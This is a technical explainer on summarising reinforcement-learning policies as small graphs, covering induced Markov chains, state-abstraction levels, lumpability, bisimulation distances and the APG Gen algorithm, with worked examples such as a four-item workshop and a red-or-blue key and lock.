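# Policy summaries for reinforcement-learning agents: turning a learned policy into a small graph

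## What a policy summary is

A policy summary is a short description of how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves across its whole environment. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can meet. The policy is often stored in the weights of a neural network. Given a situation, the network outputs the next action, but you can't read off the next fifty because they depend on where each action leads, which the network doesn't output.

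*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) explains that a trained agent generally comes with a policy and an estimate of future reward, but no plan or account of what its actions will lead to, so a human operator has to trust it blindly. Writing out the full policy does not solve this problem. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose situations combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and much other sensor data. Even a very experienced driver has never considered many of these combinations.

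Some policy summaries show the agent's behaviour as a small graph. Each node is a group of situations, and the arrows between nodes are the agent's moves.

### From a decision process to a chain

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds for what comes next, whatever happened earlier. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a demand on the state rather than on the process: the state has to carry everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. (This matters for summaries, because lumping states together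 can throw some of that information away.)

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value function of the policy is the expected discounted reward from a state onwards, if the agent follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ for the one after, and so on. Most training methods estimate this function or a close relative of it, so whoever has the trained policy can normally get at its values too.

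A Markov chain is simpler than an MDP. It has states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and no actions at all. McIlraith and Valenzano (2016), in *An Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture slides, give the step that turns an MDP into a chain, which is to average over the actions in the proportions in which the policy takes them:

Pπ(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s′|s, a)

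Once the policy is fixed, the model contains no choices, only probabilities. *COOL-MC* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying learned policies, calls the result the induced chain and notes that it fully characterises the policy's observable behaviour: the states the agent visits, the moves it makes and the probability of each outcome. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that the chain can also be smaller than the MDP, since it needs only the states the agent can reach under that policy.

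A graph summary compresses this chain. It assigns each state of the original MDP, called a ground state, to an abstract state, which is a set of ground states shown as a single node. Arrows between nodes show the agent's actions or moves with their probabilities. Any graph of this kind is a policy graph. Compression is needed because the largest test worlds of Topin and Veloso, for example, have 1,073,741,824 ground states, and a chain with that many nodes would be exact but useless to a reader.

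### A world with four items

Topin and Veloso also give an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent in a workshop can make four items and wants item 1. Item 1 requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Making an item uses up its prerequisites, and the agent can have only one of each item at a time. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4, but nothing requires item 2, so making it wastes both. Every action gives a reward of −1 except the one that produces item 1, which gives 0 and ends the task. If the agent tries to make an item that it already has or lacks the prerequisites for, nothing changes and the reward is still −1. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

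Four digits describe a state, one per item, with 1 if the agent has the item and 0 if it doesn't. In 0011, the agent has items 3 and 4. In eight of the sixteen states, the agent already has item 1 and the task is over. We can find the values of the other eight by working backwards from the end. With items 3 and 4, the agent makes item 1 with no penalty, so the value is 0. With only item 3, it must first make item 4, which adds a penalty of 1 and leads to the state with both items, so the value is −1. With only item 4, it makes item 3, which uses up item 4, adds a penalty of 1 and leaves it with only item 3, so the value is −2. With neither, it starts by making item 4, which adds another penalty of 1, so the value is −3. Having item 2 doesn't change these values.

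| Items the agent has | State | Best action | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0011 | make 1 | finished | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0111 | make 1 | finished | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | make 4 | 0011 | −1 |
| 2, 3 | 0110 | make 4 | 0111 | −1 |
| 4 | 0001 | make 3 | 0010 | −2 |
| 2, 4 | 0101 | make 3 | 0110 | −2 |
| none | 0000 | make 4 | 0001 | −3 |
| 2 | 0100 | make 4 | 0101 | −3 |

The "next state" column already gives the induced chain, which consists of two separate lines of four actions each, one starting at 0000 and the other at 0100. An agent that starts with nothing passes through four unfinished states and one finished state, and never reaches the other eleven. The two lines are identical except for item 2, and a summary can remove this kind of repetition.

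All the arrows in this chain have probability 1 because the world and the policy are deterministic. Suppose instead that in state 0011 the agent mistakenly makes item 2 one time in ten. The formula above then gives two arrows out of 0011, one to the finish with probability 0.9 and one to 0100 with probability 0.1. The mistake reduces the return by 1 immediately and by 3 more for starting over, so the value of 0011 drops from 0 to 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. State 0011 is the only state where the agent has a real decision to make, because in each of the other seven unfinished states exactly one action changes anything.

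### What other explanations leave out

Several other methods also claim to explain what an agent does, and it is easy to confuse them with policy graphs.

Saliency maps are probably the most familiar example. They are images that mark which parts of the agent's input most influenced a decision. One way to make one, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), is to blur one region of the input at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. In the workshop, a map for state 0001 would presumably mark the presence of item 4 and the absence of item 3, which explains why the agent makes item 3. It would not show that making item 3 uses up item 4, so that the agent will have to make another. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tries to make saliency analysis more systematic,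 finds that researchers typically produce maps for a few state-action pairs of a single agent and interpret them by eye. Milani and colleagues regard the conclusions as highly subjective. Better maps would still not show the later consequences of an action, because each map concerns a single decision.

Highlights cover more ground. Here the summary is a set of chosen moments, often shown as short video clips, and Amir and colleagues state the task formally: choose k state-action pairs that together convey the agent's strategy. Their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm ranks states by

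I(s) = maxₐ Qπ(s, a) − minₐ Qπ(s, a)

where Qπ(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a once and following the policy afterwards. A state is important if the worst action there is much worse than the best. In the workshop, making item 1 in state 0011 is worth 0 and making item 2 is worth −4, so the importance is 4. In every other unfinished state the worst the agent can do is waste one step, and the importance is 1. A highlight reel with room for one moment would therefore show the agent in 0011, making item 1, and that is a sensible choice.

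The reel doesn't show how its moments connect. This hardly matters in a four-action task, because a clip that includes the steps before and after a moment would show most of the run. In a long task the chosen moments can be far apart, and Milani and colleagues object that the viewer then cannot tell how the behaviours fit together. They add that importance scores of this type favour extreme situations. People judge agents better with highlights than with baseline summaries. However, *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries instead, observes that users can take in only a limited number of demonstrations and that their understanding of the policy depends heavily on which ones they see.

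A decision-tree copy covers every state. It is a small tree of yes-or-no questions trained to imitate the network. VIPER, one of the methods that Milani and colleagues describe, trains a sequence of trees and draws its training examples mostly from states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the workshop, a tree with two questions reproduces the policy in all eight unfinished states. If the agent lacks item 4, it makes item 4. If it has item 4 but lacks item 3, it makes item 3. If it has both, it makes item 1.

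"Make item 4" covers both 0000 and 0010, but the agent has four actions to go from the first and only two from the second. The tree contains the agent's rules but none of its expected moves. A reader who knows how the workshop operates can work out the moves, but for most environments this requires a model of the environment, which Topin and Veloso warn may be more complicated than the policy itself. Milani and colleagues note that a tree trained by imitation is based only on the states in its examples and only approximates the original policy. A graph built from recorded moves has the same two weaknesses.

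The last related method, state abstraction, looks the most like a policy graph because it also groups ground states into abstract ones. Researchers have long used it to help an agent learn, usually by building a smaller MDP, which still has actions, before or during training. Topin and Veloso build their abstraction after training, and the result is a Markov chain. This difference affects which states can be grouped. An abstraction that preserves the effect of every action has to keep 0011 and 0111 separate, because making item 2 works in the first and does nothing in the second. A summary of the trained policy can merge them because the agent never makes item 2.

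Size also matters less to a learning algorithm than to a person reading a summary. For one of its tasks, *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies 757 abstract states, one for potentially dangerous situations and the rest for every combination of a handful of properties. That number may suit a learning algorithm, but nobody would want to read a diagram that large. Gaps in the data also matter differently. *StructRL* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's past experience to improve its learning, and acknowledges that the graph lacks shorter routes the agent never tried. This is a drawback for learning, but a summary should leave such routes out because it describes what the agent does. A summary is less accurate when the recorded data happen to miss moves that the agent makes rarely.

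### Where graph summaries stand in the field

The most recent large overview, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and shares its title with the survey by Milani and colleagues. It sorts methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Graph summaries are a small group, with nine works that copy a policy into a graph, compared with seventeen that copy one into a decision tree. Five of the nine compute abstract states and draw the agent's moves between them. Two others convert recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, into finite-state machines.

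The labels in this literature can mislead, because "policy summary" doesn't always include graphs. Saulières uses the term for a class that contains highlights, sets of critical states and the like, and puts graphs under surrogate models, which are readable substitutes for an opaque policy. Milani and colleagues instead group graphs of abstract states with highlights, as two ways of describing long-term behaviour.

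Treating a graph as a substitute for the policy suggests a different test from treating it as a summary. A substitute should choose the same actions as the policy, while a summary leaves out detail on purpose and should help a reader understand the agent better than they would without it. A graph can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a graph with one node per ground state would get every action right, but no one could read it.

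## When two states count as the same

Putting ground states in the same node of a policy graph implies that they are interchangeable, as 0011 and 0111 seemed to be in the workshop. "Interchangeable" can be defined in several ways. Strict definitions merge so few states that the graph stays unreadable, while loose ones can produce misleading arrows.

### Five levels, from strict to loose

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the existing definitions into five levels. Each level merges all the states that the stricter levels merge, and possibly more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation via Model Transforms* (Keren, Kolumbus and colleagues) proposes using such abstractions to explain agents rather than to find optimal policies faster.

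*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the levels and what each one guarantees. The guarantee for planning applies when someone builds the smaller MDP, solves it and uses the solution in the original. The paper also covers Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every move. The last column of the table shows how many groups the workshop's eight unfinished states form at each level.

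| Merged states have the same | Is the best plan for the merged MDP optimal in the original? | Does Q-learning on merged states lead to an optimal policy? | Groups in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions, for every action | yes | yes | 8 |
| action values, under every policy | yes | yes | 8 |
| optimal action values | yes | yes | 5 |
| best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle | 4 |
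| best action | not always | not always | 3 |

At the strictest level, no two states in the workshop merge. 0011 and 0111 stay separate because making item 2 has a different effect in each. Making item 4 leads from 0010 to 0011 and from 0110 to 0111, so 0010 and 0110 differ as well, and the same argument separates the other pairs. Requiring equal action values under every policy still doesn't let them merge, because that includes foolish policies. For example, under a policy that makes item 2 in 0011 and otherwise acts sensibly, making item 4 is worth −5 in 0010 and −1 in 0110.

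Optimal action values assume that the agent acts optimally from the next step on. Item 2 then matters only in the state where the agent could waste its materials. Making item 2 is worth −4 in 0011 and −1 in 0111, so these two states stay separate. The other three pairs merge, which leaves five groups. If we compare only the best action and its value, 0011 and 0111 merge too. Comparing only the best action leaves the three groups of the decision tree in the previous section.

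Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world in which the loosest level of abstraction, which preserves only the best action in each state, isn't enough for planning. Each state has two coordinates, plus a colour and a counter that the agent can raise for a penalty. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour, so optimal action values depend on the colour even though the best action and its value don't. An abstraction therefore has to keep the colour and both coordinates to preserve optimal action values, but only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. It can preserve the best action alone with just one coordinate, but a planner that sees only that coordinate ends up with a suboptimal policy.

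These levels need some adjustment for a policy summary. A trained agent may be far from optimal, so "best action" should become "the action the agent takes", and "optimal value" should become the value under the agent's own policy. Requiring equality under every policy is also too strict when only one policy matters. Off-policy evaluation similarly focuses on one policy, estimating how well it would do from data that another policy collected. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces conditions for ignoring parts of the state in that setting.

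The strictest level can also be too loose for a summary, because it compares states by what the environment does, regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the workshop's walls are red on some days and blue on others, and the trained agent wastes its materials on item 2 whenever the walls are red. Wall colour affects neither rewards nor transitions, so the strictest level merges the red and blue versions of every state, and the graph no longer shows the flaw.

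### When the merged graph is an exact Markov chain

The arrows of a policy graph can only give exact odds if the odds are the same for every ground state in the node. The name for this condition is lumpability. Take the induced chain Pπ from the previous section and divide its states into blocks. The chain is lumpable if, for any two states s and t in the same block and for every block C,

Σ Pπ(s, u) = Σ Pπ(t, u), summing over all states u in C

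The states s and t may move to different ground states, as long as their total probability of entering each block is equal.

In the workshop, the four groups of states that share both an action and a value meet this condition, but the three groups that share only an action don't. An agent that starts with nothing makes item 4 twice in each run, once before making item 3 and once before making item 1. In the graph built from its recorded moves, the "make item 4" node therefore has two outgoing arrows, each with probability 1/2. Someone following the arrows from that node would expect half of all runs to finish in two actions, a quarter in four, and the rest in six or more. Every real run takes four actions, which is also the average in the merged graph, so comparing average run lengths would not reveal the mistake.

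A small amount of randomness can break the condition too. If the agent from the previous section that mistakenly makes item 2 one time in ten in 0011 also does so in 0111, its action probabilities are identical in the two states. But the mistake sends the agent from 0011 back to 0100, while in 0111 it changes nothing. A node containing both states has to show an average of the two outcomes, which is wrong for both states.

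Lumpability alone is too easy to satisfy. If every state is in a single block, the probability of entering that block is 1 from every state, so the graph is an exact Markov chain with one node and explains nothing. To show what the agent does in each node, the states in a node must also share an action, or the same action probabilities if the policy randomises.

An algorithm from the 1990s can deliver both properties. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan call a partition homogeneous if, for each action, states in the same block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. Their algorithm takes any starting partition and finds the coarsest homogeneous one that refines it. For a policy summary, we can start by grouping states by action and run the algorithm on the induced chain, where the only action is to follow the policy. In the workshop,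 this grouping gives three blocks of unfinished states. Two of the states in the "make item 4" block lead to the "make item 3" block and two lead to the "make item 1" block, so the algorithm splits the block in half. All states in each block then move to the same next block, and the algorithm stops with four blocks of unfinished states.

This definition of a correct summary is close to ideal, but it requires the transition probabilities of every state, and they must match exactly.

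### Bisimulation, exact and graded

The strictest level in the table is also known as bisimulation, a term from the theory of concurrent programs. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives the definition for MDPs. Two states are bisimilar if some grouping puts them together such that states in the same group have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of entering each group. (Usage varies. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats bisimulation and the strictest level as the same thing, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that bisimulation can be coarser.)

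Castro's example is a grid with an exact copy stacked on top, where each move has a 50% chance of taking the agent to the other layer. The copy doubles the number of states, but every square is bisimilar to its copy, so merging each pair restores the original grid without losing anything that matters for planning.

Exact equality is brittle. If the transition probabilities are estimates from data, two states will almost never match, and a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.5. Researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

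d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) )

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where the work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times their distance d. The definition of d is circular, but starting from zero distances and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a single solution. Bisimilar states end up at distance 0, and nearly bisimilar states end up close together.

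This distance is pessimistic because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those no sensible agent would take. It also matches actions by their labels. In Castro's example, two states have the same optimal value, but the best action is a in one and b in the other, and the distance between them is as large as the value itself. The time needed to compute the distance also grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states.

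For a single policy, Castro drops the maximum and compares only what happens when the agent follows that policy:

dπ(s, t) = |Rπ(s) − Rπ(t)| + γ · W(Pπ(s, ·), Pπ(t, ·))

Rπ(s) is the expected reward for the agent's next move from s. This version fits a policy summary much better, since actions that the agent never takes no longer count. It also comes with a guarantee about values:

|Vπ(s) − Vπ(t)| ≤ dπ(s, t)

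States that are close under this distance have similar values, but states with equal values can be far apart, because a small reward now and a large one later can add up to the same total as a large reward now and a small one later. In the workshop, grouping states at distance 0 gives the same four groups as before. However, the formula includes rewards and moves but doesn't compare actions.

### Same value, different future

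Comparing states by value, or even by the fixed-policy distance, can make different states look the same. Suppose an agent can start in either of two corridors. In both, it moves forward once and then makes one turn, which ends the task. The correct turn is left in the first corridor and right in the second. Every action gives a reward of −1, a wrong action leaves the state unchanged, and there is no discounting. Both starting states have a value of −2, and the agent moves forward first in both.

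Any rule that merges states with the same action and the same value puts the two starting states in one node. Comparing optimal action values would not separate them either, because every action other than moving forward wastes one step and is worth −3 in both corridors. Only the two strictest levels in the table keep the starting states apart.

The states after the first move have different actions, left and right, so they get separate nodes. If the agent starts in each corridor equally often, the graph has a "forward" node with two arrows of probability 1/2, one to "left" and one to "right". The corridor determines which way the agent turns, but the graph makes the turn look random. The merged node violates lumpability because its two starting states lead to different turning nodes, each with probability 1.

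The fixed-policy version of bisimulation does not detect this. The two turning states give the same reward and lead to the same ending, so their distance is 0. The starting states also give the same reward and lead to states at distance 0, so their distance is 0 as well. The merged chain is lumpable, but it has a node in which the agent sometimes turns left and sometimes right.

Topin and Veloso describe a criterion that would handle the corridors correctly. For all states s₁ and s₂ in a node, every action a and every number of steps t into the future, they want

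P(the agent takes a after t steps from s₁) ≈ P(the agent takes a after t steps from s₂)

One step after the start, the probability of turning left is 1 in the first corridor and 0 in the second, so the starting states fail the test. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the test is equivalent to checking that the policy takes the same sequence of actions from every state in the node, and the resulting graph is an exact Markov chain.

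Topin and Veloso don't use this criterion in their algorithm, which splits groups of states along features that affect the value. Checking the criterion requires knowing the transitions for every state and taking an expectation over all future states, which often needs a lot of computation. The value function already contains an expectation over the future, depends on the policy and is usually available. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values lead to similar outcomes in terms of reward, so the agent likely treats them similarly. They add that other measures could replace the value function.

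Whether two states with the same value are likely to have the same future depends a lot on the rewards. If every step gives a reward of -1 until the task ends, a state's value depends only on the expected number of steps left. Two states at the same distance from the finish then have the same value, even if the agent goes to different places from them. The workshop's rewards are almost exactly of this kind, and value works there only because there is one route to the finish. With more varied rewards, two different futures are less likely to add up to the same value, though they still can.

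When chance is involved, even the ideal criterion can count two states as the same when the agent behaves differently from each. Suppose that from s₁ the agent moves forward and then, with equal probability, turns either left twice or right twice. From s₂ it moves forward and then, with equal probability, turns either left then right or right then left. At each turn, the chance of going left is 1/2 from both states, so they meet the criterion. But no sequence of actions from s₁ matches any sequence from s₂. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that under random transitions, states can meet their criterion and still have different probabilities of reaching later nodes. They average these probabilities over the states in each node and assume that the next node depends only on the current one.

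Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a distance that closes both gaps. They were trying to get agents to cope with unfamiliar environments, not to explain them, but they object to comparing rewards for a reason that applies here too. It separates states where the policy is the same and the rewards differ, and it merges states where the rewards are the same and the policy differs. Their policy similarity metric keeps the form of the fixed-policy distance and replaces the difference in rewards with a difference in action probabilities:

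d(s, t) = D(π(s), π(t)) + γ · W(Pπ(s, ·), Pπ(t, ·))

For a fixed list of actions, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical choices and 1 for completely different ones. The published version uses the optimal policy for π, but a summary would use the agent's own policy instead. With γ = 0.9, the two turning states in the corridors are at distance 1 and the two starting states are at distance 0.9. In the example with two turns, s₁ and s₂ are at distance 0.81. Two states are at distance 0 only if they have the same action probabilities and the same probability of entering each group of equivalent states, which is equivalent to requiring both lumpability and a shared action.

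Agarwal and colleagues tested their metric on a game in which an agent learns from images to jump over an obstacle. They trained on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested on the other 268. In one layout of the training tasks, the agent solved 50.7% of the test tasks when trained with varied images alone. Adding their metric raised this to 87.0%, and adding the reward-based distance lowered it to 41.4%. In another layout, without the varied images, the agent did better with the reward-based distance, solving 17.9% of the test tasks against 9.3% with their metric. These results concern learning, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries, but they suggest that the difference between comparing rewards and comparing actions matters outside constructed examples.

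### What an error bound covers

In practice nearly all summaries merge states that are only approximately alike, and one would like to know how much harm this does. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove bounds for several kinds of approximate merging. The simplest applies when the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. Someone then solves the smaller MDP and uses its best policy π′ in the original one. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from any state s is at most

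V*(s) − Vπ′(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V* is the optimal value. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once because small errors in the merged values accumulate over the future, and again because the resulting policy can choose a slightly worse action at every step. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, compared with a maximum possible value of 10. At ε = 0.05 the bound reaches 10 and no longer rules anything out.

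This bound limits how much reward a planner can lose by using merged states, but a person reading a policy graph wants to know what an existing policy will do next. In the corridor example, the starting states have identical optimal action values, so ε = 0 and the bound is 0. A planner loses nothing by merging them because it can still choose the correct turn after moving forward, but someone reading the merged graph can predict that turn no better than chance.

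*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) gives a bound that is closer to what the reader needs. It limits the gap between the true probability of being in each ground state after k steps and the probability the merged chain predicts, and it grows at most in proportion to k. The bound also includes the initial error from replacing a known ground state with a node's average. In the corridors, that initial error accounts for the whole gap, because the arrows are correct on average over the two starting states but the reader no longer knows which corridor the agent is in.

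## Splitting states by value: the abstract policy graph

An abstract policy graph (APG) is a Markov chain whose nodes are abstract states, each with the action the agent takes there. Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, builds these graphs from a deterministic policy, its value function and a record of the agent's moves. Training usually produces all three, so the algorithm works with many training methods.

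### From recorded moves to nodes and arrows

Each entry in the record contains a state, an action, the next state, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the task. Many entries may date from early in training, when the agent behaved differently. APG Gen therefore drops any entry whose action differs from the one the current policy would choose in that state.

The algorithm then groups the remaining entries by action, so that all states in a group share an action. This is one of the two properties an accurate node needs. To get closer to the other, lumpability, the algorithm splits groups whose states differ in value.

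APG Gen describes a state by a list of binary features, each either 0 or 1, like the four digits in the workshop. For a group c and a feature f, it computes the importance

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's entries in which f is 0 and 1, respectively, and q₀ and q₁ are the average state values in each set of entries. A positive result means that states without the feature have a higher average value, but the algorithm uses only the size of the result. The importance is 0 if the feature never varies within the group or if the two averages are equal.

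*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) introduced this formula to rank features by their importance to any trained predictor. The general definition averages the predictor's output for each value of the feature and takes the standard deviation of those averages. For a binary feature, this reduces to the formula above, apart from the sign.

In each round, APG Gen finds the group and feature f with the highest importance. If that importance is greater than a threshold ε, the algorithm splits the group into the entries where f is 0 and those where f is 1, and recomputes the importances in both new groups. Since f no longer varies within either group, the algorithm can't split them on f again. The splitting stops when no importance in any group is greater than ε, and the groups become the nodes.

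The probability on the arrow from one node to another is the share of the first node's entries whose next state is in the second. Entries that finish the task lead to an extra end node, which has an arrow of probability 1 back to itself because every state in a Markov chain needs a next state. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) reuses this counting step with small changes and forms its nodes by clustering.

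### The workshop at two thresholds

Suppose the record for the workshop contains one entry for each of the eight unfinished states, with the optimal policy's action in that state. Sorting the entries by action gives three groups. Items 1 and 4 don't vary within any group, so their importance is always 0.

| Group | States | Values | Importance of item 2 | Importance of item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
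| make 1 | 0011, 0111 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| make 3 | 0001, 0101 | −2, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| make 4 | 0000, 0100, 0010, 0110 | −3, −3, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the "make 4" group, the half of the states without item 3 have an average value of −3, and the half with it have an average of −1. The formula gives (−3 + 1) · √(½ · ½) = −1, or 1 in absolute value. The average is −2 both with and without item 2, so its importance is zero.

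What happens next depends on the threshold. Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in value between the best action and the second-best one, which is 1 in their test worlds. It is also 1 in the workshop, where the second-best action always wastes exactly one step. (The rule presumably ignores ties. If item 1 needed two items that the agent could make in either order, the two best actions would be equally good and the difference would be 0.)

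A split requires an importance greater than 1, and item 3 has an importance of exactly 1. The group stays whole, and the graph has three nodes plus the end:

```
               1/2
  make 4 --------------> make 3
   |  ^                    |
   |  |         1          |
   |  +--------------------+
   |
   | 1/2
   v            1
  make 1 --------------> end
```

This is the graph from the previous section that gets the average run length right and the individual runs wrong. At any threshold from 0 up to but not including 1, the algorithm splits the "make 4" group on item 3. All remaining importances are then 0, and the result is the exact chain:

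```
  make 4 (no 3) --1--> make 3 --1--> make 4 (has 3) --1--> make 1 --1--> end
```

The difference in this example depends entirely on whether the algorithm tests for "greater than" or "at least". Topin and Veloso's graph for a world with eight items has only arrows of probability 1, and the predicted actions were consistently correct in their tests on deterministic worlds. The workshop example shows that their threshold doesn't guarantee this.

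The importance also depends on how often each state occurs in the record. Topin and Veloso generate their records from runs that start in random states. If such a record for the workshop keeps every repeated move, 0010 occurs three times as often as 0000, because runs starting in 0000, 0001 and 0010 all pass through it. Three quarters of the entries in the "make 4" group then have item 3. The importance of item 3 drops to 2 · √(¼ · ¾), or about 0.87, and a threshold of 0.9 no longer splits the group. The probabilities on the two arrows out of "make 4" also change, to 1/4 for "make 3" and 3/4 for "make 1", even though the agent behaves as before. In the four-node graph, all states in a node lead to the same next node, so the arrows keep a probability of 1 however often each state occurs.

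Records from training have the same problem. Removing the moves that the current policy wouldn't make fixes the actions, but the remaining entries still reflect how often earlier versions of the agent visited each state.

### Running time

One pass through a group is enough to compute the importance of every feature. For each entry, the algorithm gets the value of the state once and then goes through the features. Wherever a feature is 0, it adds one to that feature's count and adds the value to that feature's sum. The counts and sums give p₀ and q₀. The other two quantities follow from these and the average value q of the whole group:

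p₁ = 1 − p₀ and q₁ = (q − p₀q₀) / p₁

One pass over n entries with |F| features takes time proportional to |F| · n. Each split fixes one more feature, so an entry can go through at most |F| splits, and after each one the algorithm checks all |F| features of that entry again. The total time is therefore at most proportional to |F|² · n.

Topin and Veloso consider this favourable because there are usually far fewer features than entries, and any method has to read each entry at least once. However, n can grow quickly. In some of their tests, the record covers half of the unfinished states. With 15 items, that is 8,192 entries, and |F|² · n is about 1.8 million. With 30 items, the size of their largest world, there are about 268 million entries, and |F|² · n is about 240 billion. A running time linear in the size of the record is a real advantage only if a small part of the state space is enough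 to build a good graph.

### How large a difference the threshold allows

Topin and Veloso interpret ε as a limit on the effect of any single feature. If no importance is greater than ε, they write, then changing a feature is not expected to change the value by more than ε. The formula actually allows larger changes. A group stays whole as long as

|q₀ − q₁| ≤ ε / √(p₀ · p₁)

Since p₀ and p₁ add up to 1, the square root is at most 1/2, so the right-hand side is at least 2ε. In the workshop, having item 3 changes the value by 2 at a threshold of 1. Uneven groups allow larger differences. If a feature is present in 10% of the entries, the averages can differ by 3.3ε without causing a split, and if it is present in 1%, by about 10ε.

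The discrepancy comes from treating the importance as the effect of switching a feature from 0 to 1. Zien and colleagues describe it as the change in output when the feature moves by one standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a binary feature is at most 0.5.

Giving less weight to rare features keeps the graph small, but it can hide conditions that readers would want to know about. Suppose a delivery robot has a warning light that is on in 1% of the entries. The light means that the robot will break down later, which lowers the value by 9, but for now the robot drives on as usual. The importance of the light is about 0.9, so at a threshold of 1 the graph shows a single "drive on" node. The threshold only hides differences in the agent's later behaviour or rewards, because sorting by action already separates states where the agent immediately acts differently.

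One possible fix is to compare |q₀ − q₁| directly with ε. The threshold would then limit the difference between the two averages, but the algorithm would also split groups on features that occur in only a few entries, where the averages are unreliable.

Even then, the feature may not be what causes the difference between the averages, because entries with the feature may also differ from the others in other ways. Zien and colleagues include such correlations on purpose, to detect features that matter even if the predictor doesn't use them directly. In a policy graph, these correlations can lead the algorithm to split on the wrong feature. Suppose the record contains only two of the four states in the "make 4" group, 0000 and 0110. Items 2 and 3 then both have an importance of 1. If the threshold is lower and the algorithm chooses item 2, it still separates these two states correctly. But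 state 0010, which is missing from the record, also lacks item 2, so it matches the description of the node with 0000, where the agent makes item 3 next, even though the agent makes item 1 next from 0010.

### Two features that matter only together

Suppose a robot carries a red or blue key towards a door with a red or blue lock. Spare keys hang next to the door, so the robot walks forward whether or not its key fits. At the door, it swaps its key if the key doesn't fit, then opens the lock, which ends the task. Walking forward gives a reward of −1, swapping gives −8 and opening the lock gives 0. The table shows the value of each starting state.

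| | Red lock | Blue lock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | −1 | −9 | −5 |
| Blue key | −9 | −1 | −5 |
| Average | −5 | −5 | |

If all four states occur equally often in the record, the colours of the key and the lock each have an importance of 0, so the "walk forward" group stays whole even at a threshold of 0. The graph then shows the robot opening the door or swapping its key next, each with probability 1/2, although the two colours together determine which it does. If the algorithm did split on the key, the lock would have an importance of 8 · 0.5 = 4 in each half, and splitting again on the lock would separate all four states. The algorithm never makes the first split because it considers only one split at a time.

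This contradicts part of the justification for the method. Topin and Veloso argue that if a group combines two sets of states that the agent treats differently, at least one feature should have high importance, and that if no feature does, the two sets belong together.

The same problem is well known in research on decision trees, which most algorithms also grow one split at a time. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) gives the example of a function that depends on whether exactly one of two variables is 1. Splitting on any single variable then brings no improvement by any of the usual measures. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that trees grown this way do badly on such functions when there are many irrelevant features. In a finite sample, one of the two relevant features may look slightly important by chance, but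 so may any irrelevant feature. With 1,001 features and 1,024 samples, the paper's bound implies a probability of at most 2.4% that the splits behind a given prediction involve either relevant feature.

It is unclear how often this happens in policy graphs. *Top-down induction of decision trees* concedes that real data may rarely follow such a pattern. Topin and Veloso's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because in their worlds an extra item never lowers the value. The agent can follow the same plan and skip the steps for items it already has. The failure needs a feature that helps in some states and hurts in others, like the red key. The two effects don't have to cancel exactly, as long as the remaining importance is no greater than ε.

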